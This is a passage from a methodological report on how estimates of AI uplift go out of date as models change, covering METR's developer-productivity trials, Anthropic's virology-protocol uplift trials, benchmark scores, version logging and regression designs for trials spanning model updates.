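In one respect, a version effect might be easier to detect among experts. The novices were learning basic laboratory skills with almost no experience, so their performance would probably have changed over eight weeks with any chatbot. A scientist who has cultured cells for ten years won't improve much at it in two months. If her results on similar tasks change soon after an update, bench practice is a less likely explanation, although she may still be getting better at using AI. Active Site has suggested extending its method to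 PhD students, who would fall between novices and experts.

Staggered enrolment would also make it easier to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the model, because some scientists would get a new model in their first week and others in their last. Researchers could then compare people with the same amount of practice but different models. That was impossible in the Active Site trial, where everyone in the AI arm started together and received GPT-5 in the same session.

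## Repeated trials and how fast uplift estimates aged

Researchers can't easily measure what a new model adds when it arrives partway through a trial. They can instead finish the trial and repeat it later with newer models. The two results are comparable only if the task, the participants and the control condition stay roughly the same, which has proved difficult. METR's trials of software developers and Anthropic's trials of biologists with doctorates come closest to meeting this condition.

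### Experienced software developers

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source contributors and used the task-by-task random assignment described earlier. Most of the developers worked in Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The second trial began in August 2025 and followed the same procedure with the latest tools. It covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first.

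The estimates are changes in the time a task took, so a positive figure means that AI slowed people down.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group on its own shows that AI saved time. The shift from the earlier trial is clearer. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide (the standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one trial to the next). The first estimate therefore has a standard error of (39 − 2) / 3.92 = 9.4 points, and the estimate for returning developers has one of (9 + 38) / 3.92 = 12.0 points. If the two were independent, the standard error of the difference between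 them would be

√(9.4² + 12.0²) = 15.2 points.

The shift from +19% to −18% is 37 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a shift that large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. The size of the shift is much less certain, because its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 67 points.

This calculation is rough. Changes in time are ratios, which are better compared on a logarithmic scale, and repeating the calculation that way gives 2.3 standard errors. The estimates also aren't independent, because ten people contributed to both. If AI consistently helps some developers more than others, the two estimates will tend to err in the same direction, and part of that error will cancel in the difference between them, which would make the shift more convincing. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, so part of the shift could reflect who came back. METR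 has published both datasets, so researchers could compare the ten returning developers' results with their earlier ones.

None of the 47 new developers was in the first trial, so their results provide a separate check. The estimate for them is 23 points below the original, or about two standard errors. But METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI may have been more useful all along.

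### Who and what the second trial missed

The second trial probably underestimates how much AI had come to help, because of the refusals, withheld tasks and lower pay described earlier. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone, a 90% reduction. If one task in ten like this was withheld, and AI cut the time for the rest by 18%, the average reduction across all tasks would be about 25%. METR expects the bias to be limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, but the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI.

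A reanalysis supports the idea that the choice of tasks matters. Before METR decided whether to allow AI for a task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole trial and 12% for the tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for a single developer was 25%, although the highest of 57 estimates is usually partly due to luck.

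Recording the time had also become harder. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, so it was unclear how many minutes to count. Some also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would appear less helpful than it was. Some developers said the quality of their work also differed, for example in how many tests they wrote.

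METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but treats its data as very weak evidence about the size of the change. That seems right. At the start of 2026, only about half a year after the first trial ended, a reader who relied on its 19% slowdown would probably have had the direction of the effect wrong.

The change can't be credited to the models alone. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became much more common during 2025, and the returning developers had several more months to learn how to use AI. One Anthropic survey suggests that the software around a model matters a great deal. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's published report on how it tested the model, describes a survey of 18 of the company's technical staff, most of them heavy users of Claude Code. The majority would rather have lost access to the new model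 than to Claude Code.

### What developers and researchers report

After problems with its trial method, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

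METR prefers the questions about value because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but makes little difference to her project. This would count as a large gain in speed but a small gain in value.

Respondents answered one question for three dates, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three answers in one sitting, so these are not repeated measurements. The first relies on memory and the last is a forecast. If people always exaggerated by the same proportion, the error would cancel out when comparing years, but nobody knows whether they do.

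There are good reasons to doubt the survey answers. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

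The survey shows that people believed AI had become more useful, which helps explain why they stopped agreeing to work without it. It can't show when the effect measured in the first trial changed, or by how much. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare answers given at the time instead of relying on memory.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the original trial method as now unreliable. METR's later pilot avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI and comparing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. Because no one worked without AI, the pilot's result can't extend the series of estimates that began with the 19% slowdown.

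### Early trials in biology

In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Graders scored their answers to a set of hazardous planning tasks on a 10-point scale. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 higher for the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the experts had a research version of the model with weaker safeguards.

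Such trials were still rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an advocacy group's comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. It does not list OpenAI's study, which was 18 months old by then.

In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days for a planning task related to bioweapons, and those with Claude did better than those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares this result with a 2023 experiment of similar design, in which other researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions. Anthropic attributes the difference in results to better models.

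Better models probably explain some of the change, but the trials differed in other ways. Participants in 2023 used public models, which sometimes refused to answer, whereas Anthropic had removed the safeguards from its own models. A trial of the 2023 models without safeguards might have found some uplift. The teams also recruited different people and used different graders.

### The virology protocol trials

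Anthropic has come closest to repeating one expert trial with successive models. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task, in which people with doctorates write a virology protocol but do no laboratory work. Graders score each protocol from 0 to 1 and check it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The table combines results from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Mythos Preview (April 2026). The last column divides the average score with the model by the average score of people who had only the internet. The text of the cards gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

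| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | not stated | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 |
| Opus 4 | not stated | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 | 1.97 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | not stated |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | about 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.7 or 2.4 |

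Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained fewer than half as many critical failures as those written with Sonnet 3.7, but the improvement was not steady, and the trial conditions kept changing. Participants using Opus 4.5 had twice as many days as those using Opus 4. The Opus 4.5 control group also had more time and scored higher, so Anthropic compared each model with its own control group.

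That is the right comparison, but the result depends heavily on how uplift is expressed. Dividing each assisted group's score by its uplift ratio gives control scores of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Opus 4 therefore added about 0.22 to the average score and Opus 4.5 about 0.33, an increase of almost half, while the ratio rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97. The ratio also has a ceiling, because no protocol can score above 1. With controls at 0.34, perfect protocols would give a ratio of 2.9.

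This matters because Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, but it would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had divided the same score by that of the Opus 4 controls, who had less time. With about ten people in each group, 1.97 is also statistically indistinguishable from a ratio slightly above 2.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 then changed without a new model. The November card gives its average score as 0.668 and the February card as 0.61, apparently for the same trial, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.8, no higher than for Opus 4. Regrading can therefore shift an uplift estimate as much as a new model can.

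People using Opus 4.6 scored lower and made more critical mistakes than people using the older Opus 4.5. This may be because they had three days instead of four, although both groups had 16 hours of working time, or it could be chance. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.3 times the standard deviation of participants' scores. A smaller improvement or decline would often go unnoticed.

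### Several models in one trial

The Mythos Preview card reports the best comparison between two models. Ten people used Opus 4.6, twelve used Mythos Preview, and a control group of six used only the internet. Everyone had the same task and 16 hours over three days to do it. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the difference between Mythos Preview and the control group as significant, but says only that Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on average. The best protocol in each AI group had two critical failures.

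Even here, the groups may not have worked at the same time. The February card also gives an average of 6.6 failures for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic probably reused those results and added a new group for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned participants to the groups at random. If it recruited the later group separately, those participants may have been better virologists or had more practice using AI.

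The size of the uplift over the control group is uncertain because the card shows the average scores only in a chart, which people have read differently. One account gives 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the controls, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts the control score at 0.27, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The chart also includes the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, so one of the readers may have read the wrong bar.

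Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times with additional tools and no human participant. The resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those written by biologists using the model. The experts seem to have added little to what the model could do alone on this task. When experts add little, a trial measures the model's ability more than how well people use it, and its results will probably go out of date whenever the model improves.

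### Open-ended tasks

Results differed on more open-ended work. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic asked twenty molecular biologists with doctorates to design new biological workflows, giving them up to 20 hours over three days. Participants with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

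Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on another open-ended task, this one about catastrophic biological scenarios. Ten biologists with doctorates had 16 hours each, and there was no control group. Graders considered the overall results consistent with those of earlier models. The model had seemed to improve protocols for a known procedure but brought no clear improvement here, so an uplift estimate may go out of date for one kind of biology task and still hold for another.

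### How the exercises changed after April 2026

Anthropic released its next major model in June 2026 in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for general use. The June card contains no new round of the virology protocol trial. Anthropic describes three exercises with different designs:

- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but Anthropic reports no control group.
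- Ten chemists with doctorates worked alone on a task in the category of novel chemical agents, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift. With three controls, however, one unusually strong or weak chemist could greatly change the comparison.
- In a beneficial exercise on protecting crops from disease, six biologists each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were not.

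In the crop exercise, two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce the same plans, or 72.5 on average. At eight hours a day, that is about 36 times as long as the teams took. This figure isn't comparable to the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, because it compares estimated time with actual time, and the 1.97 compares the scores of two groups of people. Nobody did the crop task without AI, and experts can easily misjudge how long unfamiliar work would take.

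Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, this time with five teams. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without. According to Anthropic, graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The change from June is weak evidence that the newer model helps non-specialists less, because with only five or six teams, one strong team can change which kind scores higher.

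The September card reports no results from an internet-only group. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because those trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, and expert time is expensive, but it leaves gaps in the record for anyone trying to measure how uplift changes over time.

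The version tested may also differ from the one released, so an estimate can describe a slightly different model even on launch day. Because expert trials take so long, Anthropic runs them on an earlier snapshot, without the usual safeguards. For Opus 4.5, it compared automated test scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot performed as well as the final model. It made no direct comparison for Mythos 5 but expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. For Mythos 5.1, it suspected that some weaknesses were more pronounced in the version experts used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, about two months after 5.1's release.

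### Benchmarks as a substitute for new trials

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, are much cheaper to repeat. A team could run one on every new model and use the scores to estimate how uplift has changed since the last trial. For biology, the obvious candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems written by SecureBio. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it. Anthropic says that Claude went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year, and Opus 4.5 reached 47.7% in November 2025.

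The next table compares changes in this score with what happened when experts used the same models.

| Change of model | Virology test score | Results with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 47.7% to 48.3% | Critical failures rose from 5.6 to 6.6, with one day less |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 48.3% to 57.4% | Critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | 57% to 56% | An outside panel rated Mythos 5 higher overall |
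| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | 59% to 58% | Biologists who tried both rated the newer model the same or lower |

The largest rise in the test score coincided with the clearest improvement in the protocol trial. However, the experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, even though it scored about the same as Mythos Preview.

Small differences in the score mean little. The last row uses an updated version of the test, which raised Mythos 5's score from 56% to 59% and lowered Opus 5's from 59% to 55%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. A team that used them to adjust an uplift estimate would be adjusting it for a change in the test.

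The creative biology results are a more direct example of a benchmark gain that didn't clearly appear in a human trial. On an automated set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4%, which Anthropic called a substantial increase. When molecular biologists used the two models for creative work, their results didn't differ significantly. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate improvement, and its task was longer and less well defined than the benchmark questions.

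A benchmark score can also fall for reasons that may not matter to every user. On one of Anthropic's automated virology planning tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks on the scoring rubric. An expert might fill in those steps without noticing, but a novice might get stuck.

The gap between test scores and results may be wider in a laboratory. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, partly because everyone did well, and it was too small and easy to be conclusive. The much larger Active Site trial also found no significant uplift on its main outcome, although its participants had models that outscored expert virologists on test questions.

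### Task length and software development

For software, METR's benchmark covers many years of models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, time horizons would have roughly doubled between the middle of METR's first developer trial and late 2025.

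The developers' results changed in the same direction over that period, but the time horizon could not have predicted them. Developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet or its predecessor were slower, even though METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, which suggests that it could have saved them much work. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking code, none of which affects the score of a model working alone. The benchmark's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic checks, whereas the developers worked on large projects that they knew much better than the model did.

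The time horizon is also becoming harder to measure. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but by the time of its *Progress Report*, covering December to February, the best models could already do almost everything in the new version, so METR needed even longer tasks to measure stronger models. The trend is therefore least reliable for the newest models, which are also the least likely to have been studied in a trial.

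Anthropic gives little weight to impressive test scores and short exercises when it judges biological risk. In the Mythos 5 card, it argues that real-world performance tends to lag behind performance on well-specified tasks. It also notes that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes expertise in both the subject and using AI. If so, a better model may help experienced users soon after its release and others only later, as they learn to work with it.

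Estimating uplift from benchmark scores would require a score and an uplift result for many models, with the same task and control condition each time. The three cards that report the virology protocol trial give both a virology test score and a trial result for only three models: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Three models are too few to establish how uplift changes with the score, and one of the three results comes from a trial with an extra day.

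## Version logs and statistical models of calendar time

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a new model changes uplift, so a team running a long study has to look for the change in its own data. That requires a record of which model version each participant used on each date and an analysis that takes the date into account. The team also has to settle parts of the design before anyone enrols, because no later analysis can make up for a lack of random assignment.

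### What a version log contains

A version log is a dated record of which model and configuration each participant used. If participants work through an interface that the team built, the software can add an entry for every message.

| Field | What to record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Date and time, in one time zone | Matching entries to a provider's announcements and bug reports |
| Participant | Coded ID, arm and date of random assignment | Counting who worked before and after a change |
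| Product | App or API, subscription plan, hosting platform, software version | Updates may reach one product and not another |
| Model | The name requested and the identifier the service returned | Spotting a substitute model |
| System prompt | Full text, with a new number for every edit | Separating the team's changes from the provider's |
| Tools and settings | Tools available, tools the model called, reasoning effort | Explaining a sudden change in answers |
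| Filter status | Filter settings, and whether a filter blocked anything | Distinguishing a stricter filter from a retrained model |
| Refusals | Every refused, cut-off or failed answer | Measuring how often participants got no help |

The returned identifier can differ from the requested one, as when Google answers requests for a retired model with its successor. Some services also return a code for the software behind the model. OpenAI calls this a system fingerprint and tells developers to use it to monitor backend changes. xAI's API returns a similar code, which the company says changes whenever the model's parameters, the server settings or the infrastructure change. A new fingerprint may therefore reflect only a move to different hardware, but it gives the team a date to investigate.

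The team's own changes belong in the log too. A programmer who rewords the system prompt in week nine has changed the treatment, even if the provider has done nothing. The team also controls some filter settings, since OpenAI lets developers configure moderation for each API request.

Refusals need a consistent definition. If the team uses a hosted model to flag them as they occur, that model may change during the study too. It is safer to save every answer, classify them all at the end with one fixed model, and check a sample by hand. Graders who score each participant's plan as it arrives may also become stricter over six months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving graders the work in random order and checking whether their standards drift.

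The control arm needs its own, simpler log that records each month which AI features have appeared in the search engines and office software that controls are allowed to use. Without it, later readers won't know what the AI arm's results were compared with.

### Daily test prompts

A provider can change a system without changing any identifier, so the team also has to monitor behaviour. Every day it sends the same prompts through the product that participants use and saves the complete answers. It should start a week or two before the first participant enrols, to have a baseline. A useful set would include:

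- ordinary questions from the study's field, with answers that experts have already checked
- harmless questions close to the limit of what a safety filter allows
- short tasks that require each tool, such as a web search or a calculation in code
- a conversation that resumes after more than an hour, the kind of pause that triggered the Claude Code bug in March 2026

Asking fifty questions a day close to the filter's limit would produce about one refusal a day at a 2% refusal rate and about five at 10%. A lasting rise of that size should be obvious within a week, but a rise on a single day could be chance. The team should decide in advance how long a shift must last before it counts as a change. Someone who hasn't seen participants' scores should then choose the date of the change, so that nobody can pick the date that makes the results look best.

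During a staggered release, the test account may get a new version earlier or later than participants do. Running the prompts from one account on each subscription plan in the study would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### When participants use their own chat accounts

The team can't keep most of the log if scientists use their personal accounts. It no longer receives a model identifier with every answer, and it can't see the system prompt or the filter settings. Accounts also differ in subscription plans, saved memories and custom instructions. The team can't run test prompts from a participant's account without adding to the history that shapes the answers the participant gets later.

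Researchers can partly reconstruct which model versions participants used. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests browser extensions, activity logs and screen recordings for checking whether participants use their assigned tools, and these could also capture the model name shown on screen. Participants can report their plan and usual model once a week. The team can save the provider's release notes as they appear and keep its own test accounts. From these records, the team can tell which versions were available, but can less reliably tell which one answered a particular question.

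Recording everything a scientist types may also deter her from joining, especially if she discusses unpublished work with the chatbot. The same guidelines recommend telling participants about the logging and letting them consent separately to different uses of their data. A scientist could then agree to share dates and model names but not the text of her conversations.

The comparison between the arms still gives the current-access effect, but the team can no longer explain a surprising result, estimate the effect of one fixed model, or enforce any rule about new releases.

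### Choices to make before enrolment

Random assignment within short blocks of time keeps the arms nearly equal in size throughout enrollment. For example, if a computer assigns two of every four entrants to each arm in random order, the arms can never differ by more than two people when a version changes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends blocked randomization for studies with fewer than 500 participants. Staff who know the block size can sometimes predict the next assignment, so many trials vary it.

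The control arm also has to keep enrolling for as long as the AI arm does. Controls need no licences or software, so a team might recruit most of them early, while it builds the interface. It would then have few controls from the same period to compare with participants who used the latest version.

The protocol also needs a rule for new releases. The team can exclude them by pinning the model, or admit each one for the whole AI arm on a set date, as Active Site did with GPT-5. It can also randomize access by giving each new version to a randomly chosen half of the AI arm and keeping the other half on the old version for a fixed period. Both halves work on the same dates and have had the same amount of practice on average, so any difference between them larger than chance would explain is due to the version.

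Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so participants' expectations may affect their results. Randomized access has the advantage that researchers can more easily hide which version participants have, provided the study's interface doesn't display the model name. Participants might still guess the version from the speed or style of the answers.

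Randomly assigning people to versions requires many participants. In the trial with 120 scientists, only twenty AI users took part after the update, so each version would have ten. If 50% succeeded with version A and 65% with version B, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point difference would be ±43 points. The trial would need about 170 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A team with few scientists could give each one several short tasks and randomly choose the version for each task, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But what a scientist learns while using one version could help her on later tasks with the other.

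Any rule the team adopts should state what counts as a new release, whether people finish a task on the version they started with, and which model will replace one that the provider retires.

### A regression with arm, month and version

In the 120-scientist trial, where version B replaced version A at the start of month five, the team can analyse all the results together with a regression:

success = α + β·AI + γ₂·M₂ + γ₃·M₃ + γ₄·M₄ + γ₅·M₅ + γ₆·M₆ + δ·(AI × NEW) + error

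Success is 1 if the scientist completed the task and 0 if she didn't. The other terms work as follows:

- **α** is the control arm's success rate in month one.
- **β** is the uplift from version A. AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for controls.
- The **γ** terms measure how much each later month's success rate differs from month one in both arms. M₂ is 1 for people randomly assigned in month two and 0 for everyone else, and so on.
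- **δ** is the change in uplift after the update. NEW is 1 for people assigned from month five onwards, so AI × NEW is 1 only for AI users who had version B.

There is no separate term for NEW because it would equal M₅ + M₆, and the month terms already cover it.

If 40% of controls succeed in every month, β is 10 points, every γ is zero and δ is 15 points, so version B's uplift is 10 + 15 = 25 points. If AI features in search engines instead raise the controls' success rate to 52% from month five, γ₅ and γ₆ are each 12 points and δ is 3 points, so version B's uplift is 10 + 3 = 13 points. The month terms also remove the 4.5-point timing error in the example with too few licences.

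Correct formulas don't make the estimates precise. If the results exactly matched the first case, the early effect would be 10 ± 22 points and the late effect 25 ± 30. Their difference would be 15 points, with an uncertainty of

√(22² + 30²) = 37 points.

The interval for δ runs from −22 to 52, so version B could be much less helpful than version A or far more helpful. These results don't establish which version is more helpful. They also don't establish that the two are about the same, though readers sometimes infer this when a difference isn't statistically significant.

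A study would need roughly 1,500 scientists to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in uplift, compared with about 340 for detecting an overall uplift of the same size. This fits the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines* that testing an interaction (a difference between two effects) takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. Few studies of trained scientists could recruit that many, so most should make the overall effect their main result and report the share of participants who had each version.

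### When everyone changes version on the same date

Even a very large trial would leave the meaning of δ uncertain. With the simultaneous update, the team has four averages: 40% for controls both before and after, and 50% before and 65% after for AI users. From these it can calculate the controls' starting level, the change in the controls, the early uplift and the change in uplift, but it cannot divide the change in uplift among its possible causes.

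Version B might account for all 15 points, or for only 9, with the other 6 coming from later entrants' extra practice with chatbots. A popular guide to prompting could have appeared that spring, or a conference could have led a different kind of scientist to join the study. All of these explanations fit the same four averages. The control arm removes outside influences that affect both arms equally, but it can't remove one that helps only people with a chatbot.

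A team could assume that learning is gradual, add a term that lets uplift rise by the same amount each month, and attribute only a sudden jump in month five to version B. With 120 scientists, that term would widen the interval for δ from ±37 to roughly ±65 points, because a steady rise over six months is hard to distinguish from a jump near the end. The assumption may also be wrong, since people often publish a lot of advice on how to use a new model when it comes out.

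Randomized access solves this problem directly. Scientists with version A and those with version B have read the same guides and had the same amount of time to practise before the release. Any difference in what they learn afterwards is part of the new version's effect.

### Borrowing controls from before the update

Researchers may be tempted to include the forty controls the trial enrolled before the update, because it has only twenty from after it. Medical researchers face the same temptation in platform trials, which add and drop treatments while sharing one control arm. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) defines non-concurrent controls as control patients randomized before the treatment in question joined the trial. Including them can increase a trial's power or reduce the number of patients it needs.

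In the 120-scientist trial, comparing version B with all sixty controls would narrow the late interval from ±30 to about ±24 points. But if the controls' success rate had risen from 40% to 52%, the pooled rate would be 44%, and version B would appear to add 21 points when it added 13. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) stresses that the earlier patients don't come from the same randomized process as the later ones.

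A regression can adjust for such a trend if some people stay on the older treatment. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a trial that starts with one treatment and a control and adds a second treatment later. Applied to a chatbot study in which version A stays available alongside version B, their regression estimates the late control rate as

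(1 − ρ) × late controls + ρ × (early controls + change among version A users).

The model uses the early controls only after adjusting for how much version A users improved. The weight ρ depends on group sizes. If the groups of early controls, late controls, early version A users and late version A users are all the same size, ρ is one quarter, and the variance of the estimated control rate falls by 25%.

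The adjustment assumes that time affects both groups equally. If controls rise from 40% to 52% and version A users from 50% to 62%, the adjustment correctly raises the early controls' rate to 40 + 12 = 52%. But AI features in search engines probably help controls more than people who already have a chatbot. If controls still rise to 52% but version A users stay at 50%, the estimated control rate is 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 40 = 49%, and version B appears to add 16 percentage points instead of 13.

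Bofill Roig and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the first treatment's results improved less than the controls' did, the test too often gave a false positive for an ineffective second treatment. In some simulations with a success-or-failure outcome and a harmful first treatment, this happened more than 10% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 2.5%.

They also tried a regression that lets the first treatment have its own trend. This restores the correct error rate, but the early controls no longer contribute to the estimated effect. The early controls can't safely contribute in the original 120-scientist trial either, because nobody stays on version A to show the trend. The other 2024 comparison covers Bayesian methods that give earlier controls less weight when they differ from later ones. Those methods limit the damage from a trend, but with only twenty late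 controls it would be hard to tell how much the early and late controls differ.

Whether two trends are equal also depends on the scale. A rise from 40% to 50% and a rise from 80% to 90% are equal in percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 and the second by 2.25. Logistic regression, the usual method for success-or-failure outcomes, works with odds, so it would treat these trends as different. A study whose controls are quietly gaining access to AI should base its main result on concurrent controls and use earlier controls only as a check.

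### Staggered starts

Scientists who would refuse to spend a whole study without AI might agree to wait for it, as they would in a stepped-wedge trial. In this design, all groups, such as laboratories, begin in the control condition and switch to treatment on staggered dates in random order until every group has switched.

The design separates calendar time from exposure time. Calendar time is the date, which determines the available version. Exposure time is how long a group has had the treatment, which affects how well people have learned to use it. When everyone starts using AI on the same day, as in the Active Site trial, the two advance together. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) note in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that their influences on the treatment effect cannot then be separated. With staggered starts, one laboratory may have had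 four months of practice when version B arrives and another only one.

The usual analysis assumes a constant effect, and *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) warns that this can bias the estimate if the effect changes with exposure. Letting the effect vary with the wrong kind of time can be just as harmful. Lee and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect started at 6 units and faded to zero over calendar time, averaging about 1.3. A regression that let the effect vary only with exposure time estimated a negative average, although the treatment never did harm. The sign of the estimate also reversed when the effect grew with exposure time and the regression let it vary only with calendar time.

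If the effect varies only with the calendar, a constant-effect regression is safer but gives the months unequal weight. With Q groups starting one month apart, the weight of month j is

6(j − 1)(Q + 1 − j) / [Q(Q + 1)(Q − 1)].

For six laboratories over seven months, months two to six receive weights of about 14%, 23%, 26%, 23% and 14%. Month seven receives none because every laboratory is using AI by then. If the provider released version B at the start of that month, every scientist would use it, but the trial would provide no estimate of its uplift. Lee and colleagues mention keeping one additional group untreated until the end as a remedy.

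A team that treats each version as a separate intervention has a similar difficulty. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that, if effects change with length of exposure, estimates that assume a constant effect are weighted averages of those effects, and the weights may be unequal. Two versions could therefore get different estimates partly because participants had used one for longer.

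Choosing the regression that fits best after the trial is unreliable. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed a trial that removed weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards, the calendar-time model fitted best. They still advise choosing the model beforehand, based on what researchers know about the treatment, because using the trial data to choose it generally makes the final test invalid. Learning and version effects are both likely in a study of a changing chatbot, but Lee and colleagues' results cover only one at a time, and they describe models with both as poorly understood.

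### Predicting an updated model's effect from an earlier trial

The regressions so far need people who used the new version. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask what an earlier trial can reveal about a model that nobody in it used. They study tools that give a doctor a prediction or an alert, and they calculate the lowest and highest average outcome that the updated tool could have produced in that trial. The method rests on random assignment and four further assumptions:

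- The tool affects a patient only through its output for that patient and its overall performance, which influences how much doctors trust it.
- If two tools give the same output, the one with better overall performance leads to an outcome at least as good.
- One output, such as no alert, is neutral, meaning that doctors then act as they would without the tool.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

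Suppose a hospital updates its alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, so that it sounds for more patients. The team runs the updated alarm on the records of everyone in the old trial and groups the patients by which alarms sound. Neither alarm sounds for 70% of them, and 95% of these survived. Both alarms sound for 20%, of whom 80% survived when doctors had the old alarm. Only the updated alarm sounds for the remaining 10%, so nobody knows how an alert would have affected them.

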